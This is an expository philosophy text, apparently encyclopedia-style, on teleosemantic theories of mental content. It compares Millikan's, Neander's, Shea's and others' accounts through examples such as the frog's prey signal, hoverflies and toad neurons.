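That principle excludes "small dark moving thing" in favour of "frog food", but it is not obvious why the content should be no more specific than "frog food". Hall (1990), in *Does Representational Content Arise from Biological Function?*, argued that there is a deep reason why biological functions cannot give representations their contents. His examples include a fly that carries an infection and a crow standing near the frog. Snapping at the fly would not benefit the frog in either case. Millikan looks only at the past occasions on which the consumer succeeded. On those occasions the food was not infected and no crow was about to eat the frog, so the content of the signal may have to be "food, uninfected, with no crow nearby".

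Neander pressed the objection in 1995 with the example of male hoverflies, which dart after passing females. The males who left descendants did so by catching females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, quotes her conclusion that, on Millikan's theory, a male makes a mistake if he chases an infertile female, or one "soon to be the dinner of some passing bat".

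Millikan could perhaps treat the absence of crows as a background condition, like oxygen, since there is usually no crow whether or not the frog's signal occurs. It is harder to treat freedom from infection this way, because it is a property of what the frog swallows and varies from fly to fly. Her requirement that the explanation of the consumer's success be the least detailed one available doesn't clearly help either. Artiga discusses certain dragonfly neurons that fire when a small target moves across the visual field in a particular direction, and that guide the insect to its prey in about 95 per cent of attempts. An explanation of why the hunt feeds the dragonfly can mention that the prey was nutritious, small enough and not poisonous. One might call poison a "defeating condition", of the sort that causal explanations normally leave out. Artiga grants that this would remove some candidate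 contents, but doubts that it would remove enough.

Papineau's later theory faces the same difficulty. In 2016 he limited content to what the consumer needs for its *specific* function, the one it performs without the help of other systems. He takes the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system to be catching flying insects. Bergman asks why it isn't catching non-poisonous flying insects, given that the frog has no other system for avoiding the poisonous ones.

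### Millikan's reply and Martínez's rejoinder

Millikan answers that the producer must be sensitive to whatever the content includes. For the male hoverfly's signal to mean "fertile female", his visual system would have to be sensitive to natural signs of fertility, and Millikan says he never encounters any.

In 2004 she put this in terms of probabilities. Given that a shadow on the male's retina is a female's, the signal does not make it any likelier that she is fertile:

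P(fertile | signal and female) = P(fertile | female).

But given that the shadow is a hoverfly's, the signal does make it likelier that the hoverfly is female:

P(female | signal and hoverfly) > P(female | hoverfly).

So "female" belongs in the content, and "fertile" doesn't.

Martínez objects that a third comparison is just as true:

P(fertile female | signal and hoverfly) > P(fertile female | hoverfly).

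Some made-up figures show how this is possible. Suppose that 10 per cent of the things that fly past are female hoverflies, and that 80 per cent of those females are fertile. Suppose also that the signal occurs for 90 per cent of females, fertile or not, and for 20 per cent of everything else. The signal then occurs 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27 per cent of the time. The chance that a passing thing is a fertile female is 8 per cent overall, but it rises to 0.08 × 0.9 / 0.27, or about 27 per cent, when the signal occurs. The signal therefore carries information about fertile females, even though the male's eye can't distinguish them from infertile ones. This correlation is not a coincidence, because there are stable biological reasons why most females are fertile.

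Martínez reports that Millikan responded, in personal communication, by suggesting that she could accept "fertile female" as the content and stop there. He disagrees. Most fertile females also survive long enough to reproduce, and the number of predators stays roughly steady for independent reasons, so the signal also carries information about females that are fertile and won't be eaten first. He accepts that adding enough conditions would eventually produce a content about which the signal carries no information, but he thinks the content would already be much too specific by then.

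One can defend Millikan by making her test more systematic. Add properties to the content one at a time, and keep a new one only if the signal helps to separate the things that have it from the things that don't. Fertility fails this test once "female" is in the content. The trouble is that the result depends on where one starts. The hoverfly's eye responds to the size and speed of a shadow. Start with shadows of the right size and speed, and the signal does nothing to pick out the females among them. The frog's case is worse for her, since

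P(food | signal and small dark moving thing) = P(food | small dark moving thing).

A strict test that starts from what the producer can detect therefore excludes the infection and the crow from the content, but it also excludes the food. The remaining content is close to what Neander assigns. A looser test, which requires only that the signal make a condition more probable, keeps the food but also includes the unwanted details again.

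### The kimu

Paul Pietroski objected in 1992 that a consumer-based theory can leave out what an animal seems to see. He imagines creatures called kimu, who were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu who climb escape them.

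Pietroski thinks B obviously means "there is something red". On Millikan's theory it means something like "no snorf there", because the absence of snorf made climbing worthwhile, and no state in a kimu's brain represents red at all. Yet a kimu alive today might never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

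Millikan accepted the verdict. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), she argued that we must distinguish the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could not think "chow this way", since nobody can see that a plant is nutritious. The red flag does not refute her, because she can say that it makes the kimu misrepresent the crowd as a place without snorfs, much as the bar magnet misleads the bacteria. But to predict which places will fool the kimu, we need to know that they respond to red, and it is odd for a theory of their perceptual states to leave that out of the content. The comparison with the tortoise is also imperfect, because a tortoise eats the plants and so deals with their nutritional value every day, while a kimu that climbs every morning may never encounter a snorf.

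Carolyn Price, whose own theory resembles Millikan's, defended the verdict in 2001 on different grounds. She holds that we attribute beliefs and desires to an animal to show that its behaviour is reasonable, and that a wish to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than a wish to see red. Critics could reply that people climb hills for the view, so a wish to see something one enjoys seems reason enough. They could also reply that even if everyday talk of beliefs and desires serves to show that behaviour is reasonable, scientists who study vision may instead want content to explain how the animal manages to see.

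### How much the producer decides

Millikan's reply about hoverflies implies that the producer helps to fix what a signal represents, in addition to making it a representation. A case in which only the producer varies shows this. Suppose two populations of frogs have prey-catching systems with the same needs, but in one population selection has also favoured eyes that respond to a discoloration found on infected flies, so that the signal occurs only for uninfected ones. If the consumer's needs alone determined content, the signals of both populations would mean the same. On Millikan's reply they differ, because only the frogs with the better eyes have a producer whose function is to match its signals to uninfected food.

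However, the producer can only remove conditions from the list of things the consumer needs, not add them. "Small and dark" never enters the frog's content, because the consumer doesn't need it. Martínez reads Millikan's work after 2004 this way, as a consumer theory with the added constraint that a signal must carry information about its content. Millikan could say that the constraint is not new, since she had always required the producer and the consumer to have functions that fit together.

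Millikan accepts the kimu verdict, which makes the constraint harder to state. If sensitivity to a condition means being able to tell when it holds among things that otherwise look alike, the hoverfly is not sensitive to fertility, but the kimu is not sensitive to snorf either, and B should not mean "no snorf there". If it is enough that red places are usually free of snorf, the kimu verdict stands, but the hoverfly is then sensitive to fertility and the frog to the absence of infection, because female hoverflies are usually fertile and flies are usually uninfected. To keep both replies, Millikan needs a standard by which the kimu's eye is sensitive to the absence of snorf but the frog's eye is not sensitive to the absence of infection.

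## Neander's producer-based account, 2006 to 2022

Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to, so she doesn't have to explain how a frog's eye could be sensitive to food or to the absence of infection. She argued for this from the neuroscience of frogs and toads in "Content for Cognitive Science" (2006), and developed her definition of content in "Toward an Informational Teleosemantics" (2013). She gave the fullest version of the account in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017).

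The theory covers only sensory-perceptual representations, not beliefs, desires or the concepts that make them up. Martínez, in his review of *A Mark of the Mental*, explains that the representations it covers include the states that make a person's perceptions accurate or illusory, as well as states the person is unaware of, such as those that track the orientation of an edge.

### Functions to respond

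Neander's basic notion is the *response function*. A mechanism responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and it has a response function if selection favoured it for responding in that way. The pineal gland, for example, secretes melatonin when the light dims. Secreting it when the light brightens, or at random, would serve many animals less well, so selection favoured glands that secrete melatonin in response to dimming.

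This notion answers an objection of Millikan's. Neander holds that one event carries information about another if the second causes the first. But functions are selected effects, and having a certain cause is not one of a signal's effects, so it seems that no signal could have the function of carrying information. Neander replies by starting with the mechanism that produces the signal. Producing the signal is an effect of the visual system, and selection can favour a visual system for producing it in some circumstances and not in others.

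Martínez thinks Neander moves too quickly from the functions of the producer to the functions of the signal. The pineal gland has the function of producing melatonin at night, but melatonin has the function of causing sleepiness, not of carrying information about the time of day. He also points out that Millikan has recognised response functions since 1984 under another name, such as the function of the mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to its background. Neander and Millikan therefore agree about which functions exist but disagree about which ones determine content.

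(Melatonin also shows that a response function can't be enough to make something a representation, or melatonin would mean "it is getting dark". Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, report that Neander says only a little about this. She suggests that a representational system is one that evolved to mirror the world, and that representations are its elements. Most of her theory assumes that a state is a representation and asks what it represents.)

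### The two clauses

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a sensory-perceptual representation R, which a system S produces, has the content "C is present" if:

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing R in response to something more proximal than C, it did so because this was a means of producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

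The first clause excludes food from the content of the frog's signal. Selection can favour a disposition only if some ancestors had it, and no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. Ancestral visual systems did respond to a combination of size, darkness and movement, and selection favoured this response because things with those features were nutritious often enough. The signal therefore means roughly "something small, dark and moving".

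*A Mark of the Mental* explicitly requires the system to respond to things of type C *in virtue of their being C*. This gives Neander an answer to Fodor, who imagined that all flies were small dark moving things and vice versa. Even then, a fly's size, darkness and movement would cause the signal, rather than its being a fly. The requirement also keeps the content from becoming too specific. Frogs may have benefited only from uninfected flies, but their eyes never responded to the absence of infection.

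Neander uses the same requirement to explain why our visual states represent green and not "grue". Philosophers call a thing grue if it is green and someone has observed it before a certain date, such as 2040, or else it is blue. Everything green that our ancestors saw was therefore also grue. But in Martínez's summary of Neander's answer, a system that responded to grue as such would have to be ready to change its responses in 2040, and a visual system that doesn't track the date isn't ready to do that.

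For Pietroski's kimu, her verdict is that B represents red and not the absence of snorf.

The second clause is there to secure distal content. A cow affects the visual system by way of light, so selection favoured the visual system for responding to certain patterns of light as well as for responding to cows. But responding to the light was a means of responding to the cow, and not the other way round.

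### Similarity

Neander adds a requirement about similarity, which helps explain how states can have contents that played no part in the history of selection. Suppose a visual system represents lengths by firing rates, with longer lines producing faster firing. Selection could have favoured the whole arrangement, in which similarities and differences among firing rates mirror those among lengths, without acting separately on every length. A line of a length that no ancestor saw would then produce a state that represents that particular length. Neander calls such states *analogs* of what they represent. They play roughly the same role in her theory as the mapping from bee dances to directions plays in Millikan's.

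Mendelovici and Bourget object that this doesn't give new states determinate contents. They imagine a system with five states for representing acceleration, three of which have a history.

| State | What selection favoured it for responding to | One way to complete the series | Another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 to 1 m/s² | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| S3 | no history | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
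| S4 | no history | 2 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| S5 | above 5 m/s² | above 5 | above 5 |

(The figures in the last two columns for S3 and S4 are illustrative.) Both ways of completing the series keep the states in the right order. Neander can't rule one out by requiring even spacing, because she allows analog systems to stretch some distances and compress others. Presumably S3 and S4 have definite contents if they represent anything, so she needs a further principle to determine those contents.

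### The toad experiments

Most philosophers who discuss the frog stop with Lettvin's experiments of 1959. Neander complained that they had ignored decades of later work, and used research on toads by the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and others. (Neuroethologists study how nervous systems produce natural behaviour.) Egan (2022) reports in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that toads in these experiments typically turn towards stimuli of constant width and varying length that move parallel to their longest axis. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, calls this moving in a worm-like way. Crickets, millipedes and cardboard rectangles can all move like this, as can a small mouse if the toad is large. A real worm does not move in a worm-like way, in this sense, if it is stunned, hangs from a string and moves at right angles to its length.

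Researchers also recorded from cells along the path from the toad's eye to its response. Three kinds of retinal cell respond differently to moving stimuli, but none of their response patterns matches the toad's behaviour. The response pattern of T5-2 cells, further along the path in the optic tectum (part of the midbrain), does match it. These cells fire rapidly when something worm-like moves through their part of the visual field, and their activity makes the toad turn towards it.

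Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes the circuit, following Ewert. Of the three kinds of retinal cell, R2 and R3 send signals to T5-1 cells in the tectum, and R3 and R4 send signals to TH3 cells outside it. The T5-1 cells excite the T5-2 cells, while the TH3 cells inhibit them.

A made-up, much simplified calculation shows how such a circuit could pick out worm-like movement. In it, excitation equals the target's extent along its direction of movement, and inhibition equals its extent across that direction. A strip 8 units long and 1 unit wide gives 8 − 1 = 7 when it moves lengthways. When it moves sideways, it gives 1 − 8 = −7, so the cell stays silent. An 8-by-8 square gives 8 − 8 = 0, but if damage removes the inhibition, the square gives 8 and the toad treats it as prey. The real circuit is more complicated, but this may be roughly why damage to the thalamus leaves frogs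 and toads snapping at hands.

For Neander, the rapid firing of the T5-2 cells is the vehicle, and its content is that something worm-like is moving at a certain place. The more familiar "small, dark, moving thing" is a rougher version of this content. The next table compares this content with "prey".

| What sets off the T5-2 cells | If they represent prey | If they represent something worm-like |
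|---|---|---|
| A millipede crawling past | correct | correct |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthways | mistaken | correct |
| A distasteful red earthworm, which toads do not prey on | mistaken | correct |
| A stunned cricket moving sideways, in a toad with brain damage | correct | mistaken |

The last row shows that the content Neander assigns isn't just more lenient. The damaged toad has found food, but its visual system has malfunctioned, since a sideways cricket wouldn't activate these cells in a healthy toad.

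The cells' content also includes a location. Dretske suggested in 1988 that a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state occurs. According to Egan, Neander replied that this would make the location much too vague. A worm-like thing is always at least as likely to be somewhere in the left half of the visual field as in a particular small part of that half, yet the toad can tell the small parts apart.

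Because the cells send signals to the motor system, Neander is willing to add an instruction, "orient towards that place". She doesn't think these additions make the content indeterminate. A state can be right about what is there and wrong about where it is, or right about both while the toad turns clumsily. "Prey" and "worm-like thing", by contrast, are competing answers to the question of what is there.

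### What vision scientists need

Neander argues for the worm-like content independently of her definition of content. She asks what content a scientist should ascribe to the T5-2 cells to explain how toads see. On the approach she favours, vision extracts information from the patterns of light on the retina. Mendelovici and Bourget attribute to her the principles that a perceptual state can represent only things to which the perceiver is normally causally sensitive, and that later processing must be able to extract visual content from what is on the retina. A visual system therefore has to represent visible features before it can represent invisible ones such as nutritional value. If the T5-2 cells represented food, some earlier state would have to represent what the food looks like, and a theory that assigns only "food" leaves this step out.

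Biologists often talk about prey and food when they explain other things. Neander replies that the toad does not need the concept of food, even though biologists do. We can explain how toads get enough to eat by saying that they recognise certain visible features and that things with those features are edible often enough.

Collier objects that prey-catching is appropriate only when there is prey, so content that explains behaviour must mention prey. He also notes that Ewert writes about prey detection as well as shapes. He proposes replacing causation with covariation, so that a state represents whatever it has the function of covarying with. The T5-2 cells then represent both something worm-like and prey. The drawback is that a toad that turns towards a cardboard strip is correct under one content and mistaken under the other. Collier accepts this because he thinks the two contents serve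 different explanations. But Neander has already offered an explanation of successful hunting that doesn't need the second content, so it's unclear what that content is for.

Egan accepts Neander's verdict about the toad and says it ought to settle the matter among teleosemanticists. But she objects that functions explain nothing here. Researchers first find the relevant cells and then work out exactly what makes them fire. Both tasks concern the toad as it is now, and nobody can say what selection favoured the cells for until both are finished. By then the explanation of how the toad recognises prey is essentially complete. Egan also argues that calling the firing a representation is only a convenient way of describing what causes it.

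Neander defends functions by arguing that scientists need to distinguish healthy systems from impaired ones. They describe how a *normal* toad sees, and learn about normal vision from patients with brain damage. Egan replies that a computational theory has its own standard of correctness, which doesn't depend on the system's history. If a machine adds, and its states for 57 and 43 lead to its state for 99, it has made a mistake.

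This reply assumes that the machine is an adder. Someone could say that it instead computes a function that gives 99 for 57 and 43 and agrees with addition everywhere else, in which case it made no mistake. This is a version of the disjunction problem. Egan can reply that addition, unlike the other function, is well understood and helps to explain the machine's successes. That may be a good reason to prefer addition, but it makes the standard of correctness depend on what theorists find useful, which Neander wanted to avoid. Egan's point about the order of discovery seems right, but it doesn't show that functions are independent of history. We can discover a heart's function by studying living hearts, and that function may still depend on history.

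### Counting mistakes

An invented example shows how much the two accounts can differ. Suppose a group of frogs produces 100 signals. Edible insects cause 70, and small, dark, moving debris causes 25. The other five occur in a frog with brain damage when an experimenter's hand looms in front of it.

| Cause | Signals | Consumer rule: "frog food" | Producer rule: "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
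| Edible insects | 70 | correct | correct |
| Drifting debris | 25 | mistaken | correct |
| Looming hand | 5 | mistaken | mistaken |
| **Errors** | | **30** | **5** |

A scientist who treated all 30 errors under the consumer rule as evidence of faulty vision would look for a fault in healthy frogs 25 times and find none. Millikan can reply that a mistake needn't involve a fault, since a healthy beaver can raise a false alarm. Both accounts describe the same events on all 100 occasions, but they differ on whether the frog's perception failed in the 25 wasted snaps or the frog only failed to eat.

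The five signals in the last row show that Neander's account leaves room for misrepresentation, though some philosophers thought it didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses colour illusions, in which the surroundings of a patch change the colour it appears to have, to show that healthy animals can make mistakes too. If a person's visual system produces the state that represents red in response to a patch that isn't red, the state is mistaken, even if the person has good eyesight. On this account, a healthy frog doesn't make a mistake when it responds to debris, but an odd background might cause it to make one.

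Mendelovici and Bourget think that a system might misrepresent reliably even when it works properly, which Neander's theory can't allow. Human colour vision, for instance, has the function of responding to the way surfaces reflect light, but arguably it represents colours as simple properties that no surface has. On Neander's theory, colour states represent the ways surfaces reflect light, so they are usually correct. Mendelovici and Bourget suspect that Neander would deny that this sort of reliable misrepresentation is possible. The objection won't persuade anyone who thinks that colours are ways of reflecting light, but it shows that accepting her theory means taking a side on that question.

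### How far out does the content go?

Critics have paid most attention to the second clause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price (2014) and Artiga (2015) question whether it is consistent with Neander's basic idea. The frog example illustrates the difficulty. Under the clause, the signal isn't about light because responding to light was a means of responding to small dark moving things. But responding to those things was surely a means of getting food, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning doesn't make the signal about food.

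Neander answers that the clauses apply in order. The second is used only to choose among candidates that satisfy the first, and food doesn't satisfy the first because the visual system doesn't respond to things in virtue of their being food. This makes the theory consistent, but it also makes the theory depend heavily on what "in virtue of" means.

Martínez doubts that the phrase can bear the weight. Which causal claims are acceptable depends on the context, and in some contexts it is quite natural to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Lettvin's team described what they had found as "a system for detecting an accessible bug". If that is a good causal claim, "bug" passes the first clause after all. Neander sometimes gives a stricter test, and asks what a normal toad can actually discriminate, as opposed to what its capacities merely approximate. Martínez thinks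 that this leads to trouble in the opposite direction. Suppose that a worm-like object C affects the cells R only through a pattern of light Q. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then guarantees that

I(Q; R) ≥ I(C; R),

where I measures how much one variable tells us about another. The cells carry at least as much information about the light as about the object. If shadows sometimes produce the same pattern as a worm, for example, the cells can't distinguish the shadow from the worm, but they still respond correctly to the pattern. A test based on discrimination therefore favours the retina over the world. Neander can point out that her theory uses causation and not this measure of information, but then she can't also rely on what the toad discriminates in order to exclude bugs.

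Peter Schulte argues that the two clauses are consistent, but objects that they assign the wrong contents in certain hypothetical cases, and arguably in real cases of smell. An animal responds to molecules in the air as a means of responding to whatever gave them off, so the second clause implies that the smell represents the source. But the smell may represent only an odour in the air.

Schulte's repair relies on *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perceptual state the same when the stimulation changes but the object doesn't. A 2-centimetre worm takes up about 11 degrees of the visual field at a distance of 10 centimetres, and about 6 degrees at 20 centimetres. A 1-centimetre worm also takes up about 6 degrees at 10 centimetres. Suppose a visual system produces one state for the longer worm at both distances, and a different state for the shorter worm. The state then varies with the size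 of the worm rather than the size of its image, which gives a reason to say that it represents something outside the animal. This reason comes from how the mechanism works, not only from what its responses were a means to.

The repair makes the theory more demanding. Schulte has also suggested that teleosemanticists could require every producer of sensory representations to have a constancy mechanism, which would probably exclude Dretske's magnetic bacteria. A sceptic can still say that the state represents a list of combinations, such as "a large image with signs of nearness, or a small image with signs of distance". Justin Garson criticised the proposal in 2019 and recommended a solution closer to Dretske's, which depended on an animal's ability to learn new cues. Schulte replied in 2022 that this alternative fits the empirical facts badly and has trouble with response functions that change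 over time.

### Contents that cause nothing

Other objections concern Neander's requirement that a perceptual state can represent only what can cause it. E. J. Green (2017) argues that when we see something move from one place to another, this requirement implies that our visual state represents only that something is at the first location and then that something is at the second. This leaves out the movement we seem to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection by Todd Ganson (2021) about the perception of distance. Some visual cues correlate with distance without being causally related to it. For example, if pale rocks in a habitat happen to lie further away than dark ones, a visual system could come to use paleness as a sign of distance, and selection could favour it for doing so, even though a rock's distance doesn't make it pale.

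A theory like Collier's, which requires only covariation, can account for the rocks. But it also allows the toad's cells to represent prey, which the causal requirement excluded, because worm-like movement covaries with prey just as paleness covaries with distance. If Neander relaxes the causal requirement for distance, she therefore needs a reason to keep it for prey.

Thoughts about tomorrow are an even clearer case of content without a cause. Millikan and others have pointed out that tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about it. This doesn't refute Neander's theory, which covers only sensory-perceptual representations. She hoped that other mental states get their contents from those of perceptual states, perhaps together with a few core concepts, but she didn't show how.

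Mendelovici and Bourget think the gap is wider than this. *A Mark of the Mental* introduces its subject with examples such as tasting coffee and imagining a walk on Mars, but most of the book is about unconscious states, like the firing of cells in a toad's midbrain. They accept that Neander may have described the kind of representation that cognitive science needs, but they think she hasn't argued that a person tasting coffee is in a state of the same kind.

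## Accounts that draw on both sides, 2007 to 2024

Several philosophers have tried to keep Millikan's emphasis on success while giving a larger role to what a signal responds to or correlates with. Nicholas Shea proposed one such theory in "Consumers Need Information" (2007). His main complaint was that Millikan's theory could not account for a common way of explaining behaviour.

### Explaining success by truth

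John wants a beer, goes to the fridge and finds one. Part of the explanation is that he correctly believed there was beer in the fridge. Biologists explain the successes of simple animals in a similar way. But Godfrey-Smith worried in 1996 that theories that define content by success undermine such explanations. If a state's correspondence with the world is to explain success, he wrote, "it must be conceptually distinct from the fact of success".

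Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* sets out the argument that Shea built on this worry. On Millikan's theory, the content of a state is the condition that explains why behaviour based on such states succeeded. To call the state true is therefore to say that this condition holds. Explaining a success by truth then resembles the claim in Molière's play that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just the power to put people to sleep. Shea granted that the explanation has some value, because it rules out that John got his beer by luck or that someone else fetched it for him. But otherwise it only adds John's success to a pattern of earlier ones, and does not explain why true beliefs led to any of them.

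Shea's solution was to require the state to carry *correlational information* about its content. R carries correlational information about C if, for some common natural reason within a certain region and period,

P(C | R) > P(C | not R).

He called the resulting theory infotel-semantics. It is a theory of simple organisms, and on it R has the content C if:

1. R belongs to a range of states by means of which a producer and a consumer cooperate;
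2. R carries correlational information about C;
3. an evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today mentions that such states carried information about C; and
4. C is the condition, specific to R, under which the consumer's response to R has been successful in evolution.

The input condition is much weaker than Neander's requirement that the producer respond to C as such. C doesn't have to cause R, and the correlation may be local. Artiga mentions that the alarm calls of city birds correlate strongly with cats, while those of the same species in the countryside correlate better with sparrowhawks. Frog food easily meets the condition, since food is more likely to be in front of a frog when the signal occurs than when it doesn't. So infotel-semantics still seems to give the signal the content "frog food", and Shea's addition mainly changes how the signal's truth explains the frog's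 meal.

Artiga doubts that such weak information can explain success. Female fireflies of one species flash to attract males, and predatory fireflies of another species imitate the flash and eat the males. Suppose that without a flash, a male is near a willing female 2 per cent of the time and near a predator 1 per cent of the time, and that a flash raises these figures to 80 and 20 per cent. His brain state on seeing a flash then carries information about both females and predators. A false signal also carries the same correlational information as a true one of the same type, so the information can't distinguish successes from failures. Shea could say that only true signals carry information, but he also makes carrying information a condition of having content, so no signal could then be false.

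New signals cause another difficulty for infotel-semantics. If a bee performs a dance that no bee has performed before, and there is no nectar where it points, that dance has never correlated with nectar at that place. The dance then seems to have no content, when it should be false. Shea could perhaps reply that the dance belongs to a system in which angles in general correlate with directions. This seems reasonable, but he would have to rewrite the conditions, because they require every state in the range to carry information about its own content.

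Artiga also thinks Millikan can answer the original argument. A trait is an *adaptation* if it has a certain history of selection, whether or not it is *adaptive* now. Elephants' tusks are an adaptation, but they now get elephants killed for ivory. Content likewise depends on past successes, so it can help explain a present success without being defined by it. Shea had anticipated this reply and thought that moving the successes into the past made the explanation no more substantial. Artiga has a better argument from new signals. If a dance at a new angle is true, its truth can't consist in the return of a condition under which that dance used to succeed. To call it true is to say that a mechanism which has often matched dances to nectar has done so again in a new case.

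Millikan replied to Shea in the same year. She agreed that natural information feeds simple representational systems, though she meant a different kind of information, which she calls locally recurrent natural information. But she denied that explaining a success by the truth of a representation requires mentioning information. Information helps to explain how a dancing bee produces a true dance, but the truth of the dance is enough to explain why the watching bees find nectar.

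### Varitel semantics

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) develops a broader theory of what gives content to the states that psychologists and neuroscientists study, such as those that adjust your steps as you walk down a crowded street. He sets aside consciousness and ordinary beliefs and desires. He calls the theory *varitel semantics*, partly because it allows more than one kind of relation to fix content.

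The theory starts from what a whole system achieves. A system produces an outcome *robustly* if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plant that closes its flowers. The outcome isn't robust if only a change in temperature makes them close, but it is minimally robust if a change in light does too.

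Some process must also have *stabilised* the outcome, so that the system produces it now because it produced it in the past. Shea accepts three such processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the survival of the system itself. Suppose that an animal keeps going to a waterhole because the water has kept it alive. Getting there can then be a stabilised outcome even if the animal's ancestors never did anything similar. The breadth of this list is useful to Shea, because some philosophers have challenged selected-effects functions. In 2024, Shea answered such a challenge by Christie, Brusse and colleagues, which bears directly on natural selection but not on the other two. An outcome that is both robust and stabilised is what he calls a *task function*. (He also allows functions that come from a system's design.)

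To explain how the system achieves the outcome, Shea looks for internal components that stand in *exploitable relations* to the environment, meaning relations that the system can use to bring the outcome about. Correlation is one such relation. A component usually correlates with many things, so Shea asks which correlation explains the outcome directly, without relying on a further correlation. If the outcome for the frog is getting food, the signal's content is about food. The signal correlates with both patterns of light and food, but its correlation with light helps the frog eat only because the light correlates with food. Neander also excludes light, because responding to it was only a means to something else. But she considers only things the visual system responds to, so food is not a candidate on her account.

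The other relation is *structural correspondence*, in which relations among components match relations among things in the world. Shea's main example is the map in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where particular cells fire when the rat is in particular places. As a simplified illustration, let I(v) be the place that goes with cell v, and suppose that

v₁ readily activates v₂ if and only if I(v₁) is next to I(v₂).

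Before setting off, the rat activates the chain of cells for each route to some food, then takes the route with the shorter chain. The rat isn't yet at any of the places along the way, so the cells' firing doesn't correlate with its presence there. The choice works because links between cells match distances on the ground.

Correspondences are very easy to find, as Shea stressed in 2013. He did not count this against Millikan, because he thought her theory did not need them to fix content. Varitel semantics does use them to fix content, but it counts only those the system exploits. The sizes of the cells might happen to match the heights of the places above sea level, but if size does not affect which route the rat takes, the match does not affect content.

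### Doing without producers and consumers

None of these steps requires a division between a producer and a consumer. Shea gives up the division because the parts of some systems are too interconnected to separate cleanly into one that makes the representation and one that uses it. In the frog, the signal seems to run in one direction, from the eye to the tongue. In many mammalian brains, areas close to the senses send signals to later areas, which send predictions back, so each area both produces signals for its neighbours and uses theirs. Calling a state one area's output or another's input may make no difference to how the brain works. For Shea, the content of the state depends on how it helps the whole system perform its task.

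An account that starts from the task of the whole system has an advantage over Millikan's original procedure, which begins by identifying the producer and the consumer. Millikan can still say that one mechanism may do both jobs, as she did about the rat's map. But if the same tissue is both producer and consumer, it is harder to say whose needs fix the content, a question that the whole-system account avoids.

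Michael Rescorla and Kracauer think that Shea's requirements for being a representation are too weak. The flower that closes in response to cold or darkness shows why the requirements might seem too weak. Shea can reply that robustness comes in degrees, and that talk of representation may add little in a case this simple. Ganson has a different worry, that the line Shea draws between representational and other systems makes no important difference to explanation.

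Egan questions whether representational explanations are as useful as Shea supposes. She could say that once we know which of the rat's cells activate which others, and how its legs move as a result, we have explained what the rat does. Shea answers that a purely neural explanation leaves out why this activity produces behaviour suited to the rat's surroundings. Content links what happens inside an animal to distant things that it reacts to and then acts on. He wants representational explanations to do better than a "factorized" one, which describes the internal mechanism and its relations to the world separately. We couldn't tell from a list of neural connections alone that the shorter chain goes with the shorter path.

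Varitel semantics may also face the problem of the infected fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Shea fixes contents in much the same way as Millikan and Papineau do, so his contents may also be too specific. If the frog's task is to get nourishing food, it isn't obvious why the relevant correlation should be with food and not with *uninfected* food. Describing the task as "catching insects" would avoid this, but then the content would depend heavily on how one describes the task.

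### More answers about the frog

Others have offered compromises about what the frog's signal represents, while keeping to a more familiar kind of teleosemantics. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that it represents *small, dark, moving frog food*. He wanted the content to include every property that was causally responsible for selection, and both the look of the prey and its food value were. This does justice to both halves of the history. It also makes the signal harder to get right, because a thing must now have the right look *and* be food. In general

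P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B),

so Agar's content can never produce fewer errors than Millikan's or Neander's. And like Millikan's, it includes something to which the frog's eye isn't sensitive.

Martínez looks instead for what explains why the look and the food value so often go together. He appeals to natural kinds, which he understands as *homeostatic property clusters*, groups of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Flies are small, dark, mobile and nutritious because of how they develop and what they descend from. The existence of this kind explains why a frog could keep getting food by responding to a certain look. On this view, the signal means something like "fly". Artiga combines the idea with Millikan's theory in what he calls explanation-based teleosemantics, and extends it to representations that don't refer to natural kinds.

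One difficulty is that frogs eat many sorts of small animal. If ancestral frogs also ate beetles, the relevant kind would have to be broader than flies, perhaps insects, and it would be less clear that a single kind explains the whole pattern. But the content "fly" avoids some of the overly specific contents that troubled Millikan, because it applies to infected flies too.

Papineau reaches a similar content in a different way. In *Teleosemantics*, he makes the consumer's behaviour central, as Millikan does, but his general theory refers to the specific function of the whole producer-consumer system. In the frog's case, he takes this function to be catching flying insects, so the natural content is "flying insect".

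All five contents make the signal correct when an ordinary fly sets it off. The table shows some cases that separate them.

| Content | A poisonous fly | A small dark edible beetle in flight | A dark scrap of meat on a thread | A dark pellet rolling past | A large pale edible moth in flight, seen by a frog with brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | mistaken | correct | correct | mistaken | correct |
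| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | correct | correct | correct | correct | mistaken |
| Small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | mistaken | correct | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| Fly (Martínez, Artiga) | correct | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |
| Flying insect (Papineau) | correct | correct | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

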